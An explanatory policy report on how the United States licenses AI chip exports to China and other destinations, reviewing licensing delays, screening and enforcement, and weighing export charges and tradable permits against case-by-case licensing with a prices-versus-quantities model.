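# Fees, tradable permits and licences as ways to enforce limits on AI chip exports

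## What is restricted, and who decides today?

Export controls on AI chips are legal limits on which foreign buyers may obtain the processors that train and run AI systems. The United States has the most important controls. American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design most of the leading chips, and US law also covers chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The US government applies its limits mainly through administrative licensing, in which an official approves or refuses each export, or class of exports, on stated criteria. That official usually works for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

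Governments have used market-based instruments to limit things such as fish catches and sulphur emissions. These instruments work through a price, a tradable right or a financial reward instead of an official's decision on each case. Since 2025 the United States has also attached charges to some chip sales to China. Whether prices could do part of licensing officers' work better depends on what those officers do now.

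### What the rules measure

Training an AI model means repeatedly multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. An advanced AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit, does thousands of these operations at once, using numbers stored in fast memory next to the processor. Developers connect thousands of such chips in a data centre to train a large model, and need many more to run it for customers. The chips mentioned most often in the export rules are Nvidia's H100 and H200 and AMD's MI325X. These are no longer the newest chips. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's Vera Rubin line, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* (2026).

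The security worry arises because the same chip can serve a hospital, a shopping site or an army. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argued that AI built on advanced chips can speed up military decisions, planning and logistics. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) also aimed to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from overtaking those of the United States. Limiting a country's total computing power mostly requires counting chips, while keeping chips from an army requires knowing about each buyer.

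BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 or H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,980 × 8, or 15,840. AMD's MI325X, at roughly 2,615 trillion, has a TPP of about 20,900.

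In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its main threshold for controlling chips at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the same control if it has at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of processor. BIS added this density test to stop buyers from getting the same computing power by combining many smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). A laboratory can check a chip's TPP and density, but these figures don't show how the buyer will use it.

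### From refusal to case-by-case review

BIS introduced the chip controls on 7 October 2022, requiring licences for advanced chips, and for computers containing them, bound for anywhere in China. The October 2023 update extended the requirement to more than forty destinations and to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever they operate. BIS repeated that the requirement covers these companies in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026).

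BIS pairs each licence requirement with a review policy, which sets officials' starting position on an application. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the licence unless the applicant gives a strong enough reason to grant it; a presumption of approval is the reverse. In case-by-case review, officials weigh the particular sale with no presumption either way. A licence exception lets an exporter who meets its written conditions ship without a licence. According to Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024), one exception, for less powerful chips not meant for data centres, requires the exporter to notify BIS, wait 25 days and receive BIS's confirmation before shipping, while a companion exception for less sensitive destinations requires no notice.

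The 2023 rule set a presumption of denial for data-centre chips going to China. That changed after President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. A BIS rule that took effect on 15 January 2026 gives case-by-case review to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X falls just below the TPP limit. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the change partly by arguing that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology industry.

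To qualify for the lighter review, an exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their own chips, have the chips tested in the United States, and stay within a volume limit. For each product, the total computing power sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received for use in the country, counted from the first US shipment to the day of the application. If American customers had received 600,000 H200s, up to 300,000 could go to China and Macau. The limit applies to the product as a whole, and no buyer is allotted a share. It rises with US sales, and presumably stops rising once American customers move on to newer chips. BIS set the limit in aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP of all the chips in a group, but for a single chip model, counting units gives the same result.

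### One application, from filing to delivery

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company with a data centre in Shanghai. If the chips come from a factory in Taiwan, Nvidia must bring them to the United States first, because the case-by-case policy covers only exports from there. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) describes this requirement.

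Nvidia applies for export licences through SNAP-R, the online portal of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS estimates that the standard application takes 29.7 minutes, which hardly reflects the evidence Nvidia must supply. Nvidia must report the H200's specifications and how many it has shipped to American customers, and document the half-volume ratio. It must show with data that the sale will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from chips for the United States. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons use.

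The buyer, a cloud company, has to supply much of the remaining evidence. It describes its physical security and how it checks its customers' identities. It also lists the customers who will use the chips remotely and who are in, or belong to companies from, China, Russia, Iran and five other places. Because the cloud company rents out computing power, Nvidia must also verify that the company will not pass on model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, to users not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. These checks are screening, which means separating acceptable buyers from unacceptable ones by investigating who they are and what they will do.

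BIS then shares the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which may review it under Executive Order 12981 of 1995. BIS has nine days to refer the application, and the departments have thirty days to recommend an answer. If they disagree, an interagency committee takes up the case. A department that still objects can appeal to more senior committees and finally to the President. The whole process is nominally limited to ninety days, but it can take longer. Eastland and Ford, in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*, quoted an Nvidia spokesperson who put the review and licensing of the company's China sales at more than half a year.

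Officials can refuse an application, approve it, approve it with conditions, or cut the quantity. Alibaba received permission for 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it sought, according to Business Today. So officials already set quantities for individual buyers through the licensing system.

Even with a licence, Nvidia cannot ship chips to China until an independent laboratory has tested samples from the shipment in the United States and certified that the chips are no more powerful than the application stated. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, have no stake in the deal and pick the samples itself. China must also approve the imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that the first deliveries under these approvals went to ByteDance and Tencent in August 2026, and that most of the chips the United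 States had licensed for each company had to stay outside the mainland.

After delivery, oversight relies heavily on documents. Exporters must keep records for five years, and BIS has committed to routinely confirming parts of the certifications by methods it chooses. It can also ask to inspect the buyer's premises, which in China requires the Chinese government's cooperation. The risk at this stage is diversion, the movement of a chip to a buyer, place or use that its export authorisation does not allow. A laboratory certificate issued before shipment does not help locate a chip that has been moved from the buyer's premises.

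### Rented computing power and five more countries

A Chinese company can use chips it does not own by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia and sending its work over the internet. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the supplier ships nothing to the customer. It reversed that position in an interim rule released on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the change.

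An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. That is the computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a conversion that The Vanguard USA (2026) took from the news site TechCrunch. Chips split among several sites count together if the sites work as one pool. An operator that starts renting out this much computing power to such companies from chips already in place also needs authorisation from BIS, even if it did not help import them. Operators that already do so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Data centres that only run recommendation systems for shops or social media are exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

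This leaves much of the screening to private companies. Exporters must collect information about who owns and controls the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) interprets the rules to mean that if the data centre cannot or will not supply this information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. Other lawyers describe a refusal only as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping.

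The same rule introduced licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a higher risk of diversion. It also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set chip allocations for many countries but was never enforced by BIS. The table lists the resulting review policies, drawn from A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

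| Where the advanced chips are going | How officials review the application |
|---|---|
| China (with Hong Kong) and Macau, chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second | Case by case, if the exporter meets the January 2026 conditions |
| China and Macau, more powerful chips; other arms-embargoed countries, all advanced chips | Presumption of denial |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Case by case; no licence needed for recipients with US headquarters or a US parent if the exporter reports monthly |
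| United Arab Emirates and other destinations in the wider control groups | Presumption of approval; some pre-approved parties in the Emirates need no licence |
| Any foreign data centre above the 12 million TPP threshold for remote access | Case by case |

The rule for a Chinese company's sites outside China is unclear. In January BIS kept the presumption of denial for these sites. A&O Shearman's summary from November lists companies headquartered in China under case-by-case review for the less powerful chips, without mentioning where the site is.

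It has also become less clear who decides. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the November rule, which lawyers at WilmerHale took as a sign of a split within the government. They also found it unclear whether ECRA supports the whole rule, since BIS had earlier backed a bill to extend the statute to remote access and Congress has not passed it. The rule is still interim and is open to comment until 19 January 2027. BIS has since added seven companies from Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List, its register of parties that need special licences, effective 23 November. *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2025), from the regulation tracker PolicyRisk, lists the notice among its related documents. Nvidia, the main user of the January procedure, has for now stopped shipping H200s to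 China, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

### Charges, permits, rewards and penalties

Market-based instruments for chips fall into three families. One is the export charge, which is any payment that rises with the value or number of goods exported, whatever the law calls it. A current example is the 25 percent that the US government asks for on H200 and MI325X sales to China, which the law firm Pillsbury (2026) describes as a fee.

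A tradable permit system caps the total quantity that may go to a destination or buyer in a given period. Each permit lets its holder export or buy a stated quantity under the cap, or sell the permit to another eligible party. No government runs such a market for chips. If BIS capped one country's purchases at 800 million TPP a year, roughly 50,000 H200s, it could auction the permits in small lots. A cloud company that had bought too many could then sell some to a carmaker that valued them more, and BIS would not have to judge how many each company should get. The half-volume limit of January 2026 is already a cap measured in TPP, but nobody can buy or sell rights under it.

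Financial penalties and rewards influence behaviour after the rules are set. In January 2026 BIS imposed a $1.5 million penalty on Exyte, a German engineering company, after its Shanghai affiliate admitted to causing illegal transfers of about $2.8 million in semiconductor-related items, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The items were not AI chips, but a company that diverted H200s would face the same kind of penalty. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have BIS pay informants a share of the fines it collects.

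Allocation means deciding how many chips go to whom, and enforcement means making people obey that decision. BIS was allocating when it allowed Alibaba 75,000 chips, and it is enforcing when it fines a company for an illegal transfer. The difference is easy to miss because licensing officers do both with a single file. For example, the customer checks in an H200 application help officials choose the buyer and give them something to hold the buyer to afterwards.

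A price may do one of these jobs well and the other badly. A charge can reduce demand, because buyers who value the chips at less than the new price drop out, but it gives nobody a reason to report smuggling and may encourage some buyers to smuggle. A bounty for informants can expose smuggling but does not help decide how many chips China should receive. The permit market in the example would determine how many chips the cloud company and the carmaker each get. If the carmaker were a front for a weapons laboratory, the sale would still go through at the market price unless an official had investigated the carmaker before letting it bid.

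## How well has administrative licensing worked?

Licensing works well if officials decide quickly, identify dangerous buyers, treat similar cases alike and find out where the goods end up. BIS decided fairly quickly until 2025, when it slowed down sharply. It checks only a small share of exports after shipment. Most published figures cover everything BIS licenses, from firearms to supercomputers, so they are only indirect evidence about AI chips.

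### How long exporters wait

In ECRA, Congress asked the Commerce Department to try to decide applications generally within 30 days. Regulations from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require the bureau to resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, though the same section stops the clock for some delays, such as those the applicant agrees to. *BIS Licensing Efficiency Act of 2026* (Meeks, 2026), a proposal to speed up licensing, quotes both deadlines.

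In 2023 BIS took 38 days on average to process a licence application, about a week over the 30-day target. In 2025 it took 62 days, although it processed only about 30,500 applications, a fifth fewer than in 2023. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited these averages from BIS's annual reports in a July letter. Such averages normally leave out pending applications, so an application that has waited a year does not raise the figure until it is decided.

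Exporters report longer waits. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a reprint of an April 2026 Bloomberg investigation, includes processing times that the Semiconductor Industry Association collected from members such as Intel and AMD. Technology exporters gave still longer times in a survey for *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and companies with stuck applications have more reason to answer than others. CSIS also could not separate licences for allies from licences for countries of concern.

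| Licences covered | Period | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| All BIS applications, official average | 2023 | 38 days |
| All BIS applications, official average | 2025 | 62 days |
| Chip companies' exports to allies such as Canada and Japan, industry average | First half of 2025 | 76 days |
| Technology exporters in the CSIS survey | 2026 | Average above 180 days for 56 percent of respondents, above 300 days for 33 percent |
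| Nvidia's H200 sales to China, by Nvidia's account | 2026 | More than half a year |

In a survey reported in the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), some companies said their applications had been pending for one to two years. The council represents American companies that do business with China and want faster approvals, but the official and private figures are all consistent with each other.

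The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined the bureau's staffing in *Export Controls* (2025). Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles applications, had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, while the number of applications it processed each year rose by 53 percent between 2013 and 2023. Its staff were therefore stretched well before the slowdown, yet they still averaged 38 days per application in 2023. BIS decided applications case by case then, as it does now, so that practice alone cannot explain why the wait grew.

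Staff departures probably explain part of it. Bloomberg found that nearly a fifth of Export Administration's employees had left since early 2024. At least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences had gone.

Political decisions explain another part of the delays. BIS put applications on hold in February 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Bombarded With Questions, Export Licensing Backlog Amid Policy Review* (2025), and Bloomberg found that a pause was still in effect in March. Several people told Bloomberg that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which his predecessors rarely did. When companies complained about delays, he reportedly told them to call him to get a licence approved.

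A person familiar with BIS's operations told Bloomberg that closer control had not caused a backlog. The person attributed the drop in processed licences partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. But the shutdown began on 1 October 2025, just after the fiscal year that BIS's 2025 report covers. A fall in applications could explain why BIS processed fewer of them, but it should have shortened the wait.

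The delay might be worthwhile if it improved screening. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress that officials had rubber-stamped licences before this administration, even for sensitive technologies. He did not say how many bad buyers the longer reviews had caught.

Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, offered his Licensing Efficiency proposal as an amendment to a larger bill in June 2026. Under the proposal, BIS "should" decide within 90 days and must give the applicant an explanation after 120. BIS would also have to report average and median waits every quarter, by country and type of product, and the head of the GAO would audit the process. Exporters would still need a licence to ship, even if BIS took longer than 90 days. The proposal would mainly provide more information, including the number of applications that have waited 90 days or more,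 which the published average does not show.

### What reviewers know about a buyer

Accuracy is harder to measure than speed. Officials may never learn that they approved a dangerous buyer, and they almost certainly won't learn that they refused a harmless one. BIS approved 85 percent of the applications it processed in fiscal 2023, but that could be because most applicants were harmless or because officials were lax. The information reviewers had when they made their decisions is better evidence of accuracy.

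BIS writes reports on how risky a foreign buyer or middleman is, and stores them on a classified website. The Defense and Energy Departments also review licence applications, but the GAO found that only a limited number of their staff could open the website. BIS did not include the reports in the system it uses to send out applications, so Energy officials did not always know that a report existed. Some reviewers recommended refusing a licence just to start the dispute process, because BIS shares more information during it. This wastes time and makes disagreements between agencies look more serious than they are.

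These are faults in the bureau's computer systems and working habits. BIS had asked for $3.5 million in its 2025 budget to start modernising the systems, a small sum compared with the $191 million it received in 2024. The Commerce Department accepted all the GAO's recommendations, which included giving reviewers access to all relevant information.

Officials also screen buyers against lists, above all the Entity List. BIS added 465 entries in 2023, but Warren wrote in late July 2026 that it had added none since 9 October 2025. She cited reports that the bureau had declined to list more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the Commerce Department had been slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed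 for Nvidia Chip Exports*, 2026). The US government is investigating whether Megaspeed diverted Nvidia chips to China. If officials had already flagged these companies, the obstacle was a decision not to act or a failure to get others to agree, rather than difficulty finding them.

### The licence records of November 2026

Outsiders can rarely check how BIS treats particular buyers. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the bureau had given Congress a list of H200 applications in confidence. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under ECRA to publish licensing information on Nvidia's and AMD's chips for China. The committee called the release the most detailed disclosure in the statute's history (*Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority*, 2026).

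According to records covering December 2025 to 11 May 2026, Nvidia and AMD asked to sell more than 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to companies in China or with Chinese parents. BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, over 21 applications. The approvals included 272,000 chips for four companies that are now on the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of what it considers Chinese military companies operating in the United States.

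| Company | Chips approved | When the Pentagon listed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

These companies account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). But when BIS made its decisions, only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list, and its share was 17 percent. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) dates the addition of Alibaba, Baidu and BYD to 8 June, four weeks after the records end.

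Officials did have some warning about the others, because a version of the list that appeared briefly in February had named Alibaba and Baidu, according to Fortune (2026). A listing has few immediate legal effects, mainly limits on military contracts and research funding, and is separate from the Entity List. BIS could therefore lawfully license sales to Tencent, though the Pentagon's opinion of the company was public and the Defense Department takes part in reviewing licences.

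The government therefore probably approved the Tencent sales because it was willing to let large Chinese technology companies buy this class of chip, whatever the Pentagon called them, and not out of ignorance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described its January rule as following President Trump's December announcement on the H200. Anyone who thinks the approvals were a mistake is objecting mainly to the policy, and under the same policy Tencent could have bought the same chips through an auction.

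The committee's other allegation, that Nvidia had asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its sales, is more troubling for licensing as a method. *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, cites an application of 6 April to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service in Hong Kong. The New York Times and the intelligence firm Strider Technologies, whose research RedState draws on, traced the buyer to a parent company, Century Litong, in which the sister of Megaspeed's former chief executive owns a significant stake. Century Litong's parent also owns most of a company that makes components for Chinese radar and missile systems.

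The committee described only licence requests and possible fronts. If officials refused those requests, the screening worked. The records do show that officials can learn little from applicants' own risk assessments. According to the committee, every Nvidia and AMD application rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the rating cannot help officials distinguish one buyer from another. Sellers also have a financial reason to give that rating.

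BIS replied that it had a long record of openness with Congress about approvals and rejections of these chips, and pointed to the January rule's extra security requirements. Nvidia said that its limited shipments were legal and authorised, that the approvals covered small volumes under strict conditions, and that it had stopped shipping despite holding licences. AMD said that it complied with US export law and had rigorous procedures for doing so. In the replies reported by the Associated Press, none of the three specifically addressed the alleged fronts.

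The approvals had also led to few shipments by July. RedState found no completed shipments to China in the records, and Kessler told the committee that month that deliveries had begun but were very few. If a buyer on the list was a bad choice, most of the harm had probably not happened by then. With so few chips delivered, it is also hard to judge how well the conditions BIS attached work.

### Similar cases, different answers

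The GAO's clearest evidence of inconsistency concerns licence conditions. A condition might forbid the buyer to pass a technology on, or restrict what the buyer may make with it. Reviewers told the GAO that conditions take considerable effort to write and are critical to reducing security risks, for instance when technology is going to a country that makes aerospace components for China. Defense Department officials said BIS had removed conditions from seven licences without consulting them. The interagency Operating Committee had already agreed to those conditions after a dispute.

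BIS disputed part of this account, saying it had kept the conditions on two of the licences. It said it had removed conditions from three others that repeated promises the exporter had already made, and conditions from the last two that did not apply to the transaction. BIS relied on a memorandum it had sent to the other departments in 2014. Defense officials called the memorandum outdated and confusing, and doubted that the departments had ever agreed to it.

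The Defense Department discovered that BIS had removed agreed conditions from seven licences only because its officials were looking up earlier licences as precedents for new applications. Otherwise, they would have gone on believing that the conditions were in force. This is more worrying than the removals themselves, since seven licences is a tiny number beside tens of thousands of applications a year and BIS may have had good reasons. BIS said that it agreed in 2023 to send such disagreements to the dispute process, but the GAO noted that these seven cases had already been through it.

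Inconsistency over time has mostly come from politics. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending export restrictions to companies partly owned by firms on the Entity List. The government suspended it within weeks as part of a trade truce with China, so the same subsidiary could face different rules within one autumn. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes BIS tightening some controls while retreating from others. In the US-China Business Council's survey, 30 percent of respondents thought BIS largely or moderately followed its own procedures and timelines, compared with 47 percent for other export control agencies.

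Alibaba received about 8 percent of the chips it sought, while BIS approved about 26 percent of the chips requested overall. There may be a sound reason for the gap, such as a security concern about Alibaba or an unusually large request. But the January rule does not set a share for each buyer, so an outsider cannot tell whether the gap is justified or arbitrary.

### After the goods leave

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces its rules with a small staff. Its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* lists about 150 criminal investigators and gives their average caseload as 26 in one passage and 23 in another. Agents who do similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations handle 6 to 10 cases each. BIS admitted that the caseload kept its agents from addressing many potential violations.

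The bureau also makes end-use checks, which verify that a foreign buyer is genuine or that it is using the goods as the licence requires. BIS made 1,033 of these checks in fiscal 2013, 1,509 in fiscal 2023 and more than 1,440, across 60 countries, in fiscal 2024. It approved about 32,000 applications in 2023, so it made fewer than five checks for every hundred approvals. This ratio overstates how often BIS follows up on approved licences, because it makes some of the checks before it decides on a licence.

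When BIS wrote its 2026 request, it had 12 export control officers overseas, in ten cities including Beijing and Hong Kong. If every city had at least one officer, Beijing and Hong Kong had at most four between them. If the H200 approvals had led to deliveries, those officers would have had to verify the location of several hundred thousand chips, alongside everything else that American companies ship to China.

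More officers would help only up to a point, because BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to visit buyers in China. The government can delay a visit, which may give the buyer time to prepare. BIS can respond by refusing that buyer's next licence, but it cannot inspect the site without China's consent. This limit comes from Chinese sovereignty and would apply equally to chips sold under a charge or a tradable permit.

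Congress has already given BIS more money for enforcement. *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) puts the bureau's fiscal 2026 budget at $235 million and its request for 2027 at $450 million and 1,077 positions. Kessler told Congress that the enforcement unit would grow from 299 positions to 669, and its staff abroad from 25 to 65. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) reported that the request includes 290 more enforcement agents in the United States. The $11.7 million increase that Kessler described would give Export Administration only 38 more positions, for engineers and technical experts who support enforcement. The plan would therefore do much more for follow-up than for the application queue.

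It is hard to tell whether these are the right numbers. The GAO found that BIS had not done bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016 and could not show how it had arrived at its annual staffing requests. The bureau supplied counts of licences and checks, but these do not show how long each task takes or how many people it needs.

*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (Peters 2026) makes a financial case for expanding export enforcement at BIS. David Peters, who runs the unit, told Congress that it cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and produced $192 million in penalties, plus $81 million in forfeited property. But penalties are an erratic measure of enforcement. BIS reported only about $11.5 million in fines and civil penalties for the previous fiscal year, and $95 million of the penalties it imposed in 2025 came from a single case against the software company Cadence. A large fine can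 reflect one big violator and is little guide to how many smaller ones escaped. Still, agents each have more than twenty cases and are clearly short of time. Hiring more of them could fix that without changing how BIS decides on licences.

### What better staffing would not fix

Some delay would remain even if BIS had enough officers and a steady policy, because harmless buyers have to wait until somebody has read their files and found them harmless. Even in 2023, the average applicant waited more than five weeks, and most got a licence in the end. But the government can spare routine exports this wait by writing more licence exceptions, without setting a price. Delay is an even weaker argument for market-based instruments in the case of H200s. The 21 applications in the House records asked for an average of about 160,000 chips each, and BIS handles some 30,500 applications a year. Officials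 have time to study so few files closely, and a price would save them little work.

A more serious weakness is that officials who set quantities have little way of knowing how many chips a buyer such as Alibaba really needs. A buyer loses almost nothing by asking for too many, and if it expects officials to cut its request, it has good reason to inflate it. The companies sought roughly four times as many chips as BIS approved, and nobody can say how much of that was real demand. Making buyers pay for each permit would give them a reason to ask only for what they could use, which hiring more licensing officers would not do.

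Deciding case by case also gives a lot of power to whoever signs the licences. The 2025 pause and Kessler's reported vetoes were political choices, and different leaders could have made better ones. But these choices were easy to make because no sale could proceed without a signature. A government can also change a charge or a cap for political reasons, but every exporter would see the change, while a licence application can go unanswered for months without explanation.

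Despite these drawbacks, licensing lets officials act on information they can't publish. Suppose two cloud companies in Shanghai want the same number of H200s, and an intelligence report connects one of them to a missile laboratory. Officials can refuse that company and approve the other without revealing the source. They can also approve part of a doubtful sale, or require extra security measures at one data centre but not another. Nazak Nikakhtar, who was acting head of BIS in Trump's first term, praised this flexibility. She told Bloomberg that confidential, case-by-case requirements for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were stricter than the countrywide chip caps the Biden administration had planned.

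The value of this defence depends on whether officials use what they know. An intelligence report is no help if the Energy Department's reviewer never learns of it, and a licence condition has no effect once BIS removes it. Even so, it took research into New Century Lettall's owners to find out who was behind the company, and putting a price on exports would not have revealed this.

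## When would a price or a cap do better than case-by-case decisions?

Investigating buyers is most useful when some are much more dangerous than others. The economic theory of charges and caps starts from a simpler case, in which a chip does the same harm whoever buys it and only the total number matters. Its answers are fairly clear in that case, but they change a good deal when buyers differ.

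### A charge equal to the harm

When Nvidia sells an H200 to a Chinese company, both expect to gain. If the sale also weakens American security, that loss falls on people who had no say in the deal. Economists call this an external cost. A corrective, or Pigouvian, charge adds the harm done by one more chip to its price. If the charge is $10,000, a sale goes ahead only if it is worth at least that much to the buyer and seller together, and officials don't have to find out what the chips are worth to each company.

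Such a charge does not remove all the harm. In a textbook example from eCampusOntario's *‘Internalizing’ an Externality*, a tax of $5 a unit cuts an industry's output from 100 units to 80, and making those 80 still causes pollution. The government accepts the remaining pollution because the 80 units are worth more than the damage from making them. If the goal is for no advanced chip to reach China, the policy needed is a ban, which works like a charge so high that nobody will pay it.

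A government with full knowledge could achieve the same result with a cap or a charge. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Weitzman pointed out that it could announce either the right quantity or the price that leads people to choose that quantity. He also disputed the common view that prices save the government from having to gather information, since it needs the same facts to work out either number. He noted that even private companies rarely run their own divisions by internal prices, and that Ford and General Motors had tried this on a limited scale and then returned to ordinary planning.

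### When the government has to guess demand

Charges and caps stop being equivalent when the government is unsure how much buyers will want. If demand surges, sales rise under a charge, whereas under a cap the number of chips stays the same and they only become more valuable.

Weitzman worked out whether a price or a cap is better on average, assuming that the relevant curves are roughly straight near the target. He wrote about the costs and benefits of producing something useful, but the same mathematics applies to chip exports. Let c be the rate at which the gain from one more chip falls as sales grow, and b the rate at which the security harm from one more chip rises. Let s² be the variance of the demand shocks, which is the average of their squares.

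If demand shifts by some amount, sales under a charge shift by that amount divided by c. This flexibility adds gains of s²/(2c) on average, because buyers get more chips when they value them most. It also adds harm of bs²/(2c²) on average, because the extra harm when sales are high is greater than the harm avoided when sales are low. The charge's net advantage over the cap is therefore s²(c − b)/(2c²), which is positive if the gains curve is steeper than the harm curve and negative if it is less steep. Greater uncertainty about demand increases the difference between the two policies but doesn't change which does better.

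In an invented example, q is the number of chips sold in a year, in units of 100,000, and values are in thousands of dollars per chip. The marginal gain, net of the cost of supplying the chip, averages 30 − 2q, so c is 2. It is $6,000 above that average in half of all years and $6,000 below it in the other half, so s² is 36. The marginal harm is bq.

If b is 4, the expected gain from one more chip equals the harm it does when 30 − 2q = 4q, so the best cap is 5, or 500,000 chips. At that cap, one more chip does $20,000 of harm, so the best charge is $20,000 per chip. If b is 0.5, the same steps give a cap of 12, or 1.2 million chips, and a charge of $6,000. The ideal sales in the table are what a government would choose if it knew that year's demand in advance.

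| | Steep harm (b = 4) | Flat harm (b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Best cap | 500,000 chips | 1,200,000 chips |
| Best charge | $20,000 a chip | $6,000 a chip |
| Sales under the charge, high and low demand | 800,000 and 200,000 | 1,500,000 and 900,000 |
| Ideal sales, high and low demand | 600,000 and 400,000 | 1,440,000 and 960,000 |
| Better instrument | Cap, by 9 (about $0.9 billion a year) | Charge, by 6.75 (about $0.7 billion a year) |

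If the harm from each additional chip rises steeply as exports grow, the cap leaves exports 100,000 chips away from the ideal level, and the charge leaves them 200,000 away. If that harm rises slowly, the gap is 240,000 chips under the cap and 60,000 under the charge.

The government may also be unsure about the harm. In Weitzman's model, this uncertainty doesn't affect the choice between a charge and a cap as long as harm and demand vary independently. For AI chips, harm and demand may well rise together, for instance if Chinese orders surge because the armed forces are expanding. A charge would then let more chips through when each one does the most harm. In the flat case, the charge's advantage disappears if the harm per chip is $2,250 higher when demand is high and $2,250 lower when demand is low.

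Under a charge, the chips go to the buyers who value them most. Weitzman noted that a cap has the same benefit if permits can be traded, as the economist J. H. Dales had proposed for pollution.

### How steep is the harm from AI chips?

How fast the harm rises is easy to confuse with how large it is. If every chip did exactly $100,000 of harm, from the first to the millionth, the harm curve would be flat, and a charge of $100,000 per chip would be at least as good as any cap. A steep curve means that the 600,000th chip does much more harm than the 500,000th. So if AI chips are very dangerous, that is a reason for strict limits, but it doesn't show that a cap is the right way to set them.

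With weapons, a small change in quantity can have a very large effect. Weitzman gave the example of a defence just strong enough to neutralise an opponent's offence, where falling slightly short makes an enormous difference. He thought it unwise to rely on prices in such cases. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium, so the kilogram that completes that amount matters far more than the first. Chips would have a comparable threshold if a dangerous AI model needed a computing cluster of a certain size and China couldn't build one without American chips.

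Other considerations suggest a flatter curve. A developer with too few chips can train a model for longer, write more efficient software or buy some chips from Huawei. Many chips are used to run existing models for customers, and for that use the second half million chips probably add about as much as the first. These make a sharp threshold less likely but don't rule one out.

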